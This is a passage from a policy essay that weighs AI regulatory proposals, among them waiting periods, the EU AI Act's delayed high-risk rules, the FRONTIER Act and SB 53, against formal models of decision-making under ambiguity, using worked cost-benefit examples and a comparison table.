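The licensing example gives a rough idea of when such a wait is worthwhile. For a release that nobody could reverse, learning which expert is right was worth 15 billion to a regulator who averages the estimates. A wait that costs 5 billion is therefore worthwhile if the chance of learning the answer is more than one in three. With a 1 per cent chance of learning it each day, a 60-day wait would meet that threshold, but a 14-day wait at the same total cost would not. A shorter wait should cost less, however. At the same daily cost as the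 60-day wait, a 14-day wait would cost about 1.2 billion and would also be worthwhile.

The main difficulty comes when the period ends and the testers have found nothing decisive. A maxmin regulator would want to keep waiting, but a fixed limit lets the company go ahead. The power to block training that Amodei proposes might cover such cases, but the government would then need a standard for using it, which again raises the question of how much proof is enough.

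Anthropic's October draft did not include these ideas. Cimino said some of them were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legal text. Anthropic has meanwhile taken some steps on its own that rivals do not have to match. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay to the training of Anthropic's next model, and Parekh puts the delay at six weeks or more.

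### Changing the rules

A rule written without good evidence should be easy to revise when the evidence improves. The EU's largest revision of its AI Act so far was prompted by late technical standards rather than better evidence. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems depend on these standards, which explain in detail how a company can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

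Because of such delays, the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the final approval in June. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Companies therefore have at least another year to sell these systems without meeting the requirements, although nobody had shown that the systems were safer than lawmakers had thought. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the EU only postponed excessive demands instead of removing them.

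General-purpose models have no official standards either, and by October the Commission had not asked for any. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead. Following the Code is a practical way to comply, but according to the European Parliament briefing, only following an official standard creates a legal presumption that a company has complied.

American lawmakers have responded more directly to events. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on keeping models contained. One incident can reveal a gap in a bill, but it may also lead lawmakers to focus on the latest failure and neglect less vivid ones.

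The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review their rules for companies' safety plans every year, but it would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the California and New York laws among the act's targets. A single national rule would spare companies from conflicting demands but make it harder to learn which rules work, since nobody could compare a state that required strict audits with one that did not.

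### Whether to wait for evidence

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that requiring strong evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some dangers. Harms that are new or hard to measure produce little evidence, and AI companies control much of the information that would reveal them. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper therefore recommends that the first AI rules produce evidence, and lists 15 ways to do this, such as requiring companies to document and report risks.

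Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, put more emphasis on basing rules on credible evidence. They want policymakers to consider how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines. Otherwise, a government might restrict a model for giving people information they could easily find elsewhere. They also want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, monitor harms and protect independent researchers, rather than simply wait.

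The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. They differ more on how to handle a serious danger when the evidence remains limited. If permission is the default and regulators must wait until the evidence convinces everyone, the most optimistic expert can veto regulation, as under Bewley's rule. If the government instead acts on every alarming possibility, the most worried expert's view is enough to trigger regulation.

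Rules that produce evidence avoid much of this dispute because they are cheap. Suppose that audits and incident reports cost $20 million for each model and give officials an extra 5 per cent chance of preventing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $950 billion, the optimist's estimate of 0.1 per cent implies a benefit of 0.001 × 0.05 × 950 billion, or $47.5 million. Even the optimist should therefore support both measures, and the worried expert would value them 80 times as highly.

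The calculation assumes that someone can act on the results. California could receive a report of a serious danger under SB 53, but the law gives it no power to stop the release. The report might still persuade the company to change its plans or the legislature to pass a stronger law, but either could happen too late to prevent harm. Casper and colleagues are right that governments need to collect evidence before they can base policy on it. I think governments also need to decide in advance what they will do if the evidence points to danger, or is still inconclusive when a company is ready to release its model.

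### Which decision models the rules resemble

Each of these rules works somewhat like one of the formal decision models. As with regulators' decisions, the resemblance does not show how the drafters felt about ambiguity, because they could have written the same text if they had estimated the danger to be high or made a political compromise. The table compares only how the rules and proposals would operate.

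| Rule or proposal | Closest decision model | Similarity | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Bewley's rule, with delay as the default | The maker must show compliance before selling | Meeting the requirements does not prove that a system is safe |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Robust control | The Code of Practice adds a safety margin to the company's estimate | The company proposes the margin |
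| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Bewley's rule, with permission as the default | Release goes ahead despite disagreement | Neither law lets officials block a release even if every expert agrees |
| FRONTIER Act, assessors' test | Subjective expected utility | Assessors weigh benefits and harms by their probability | Assessors do not have to look for the best option |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Confidence-based rule | A longer suspension needs a firmer finding | Only imminent risks count |
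| Anthropic's draft bill | Bewley's rule, with permission as the default | The model stays available until the government proves its case | A court can rule against the model without unanimous experts |
| Amodei's waiting period | Expected utility with a chance to learn | Delay gives testers time to find problems | The length does not depend on what they find |
| Company capability thresholds | Maxmin, when tests are inconclusive | Some companies have acted on the worst plausible result | Companies can change their own commitments |
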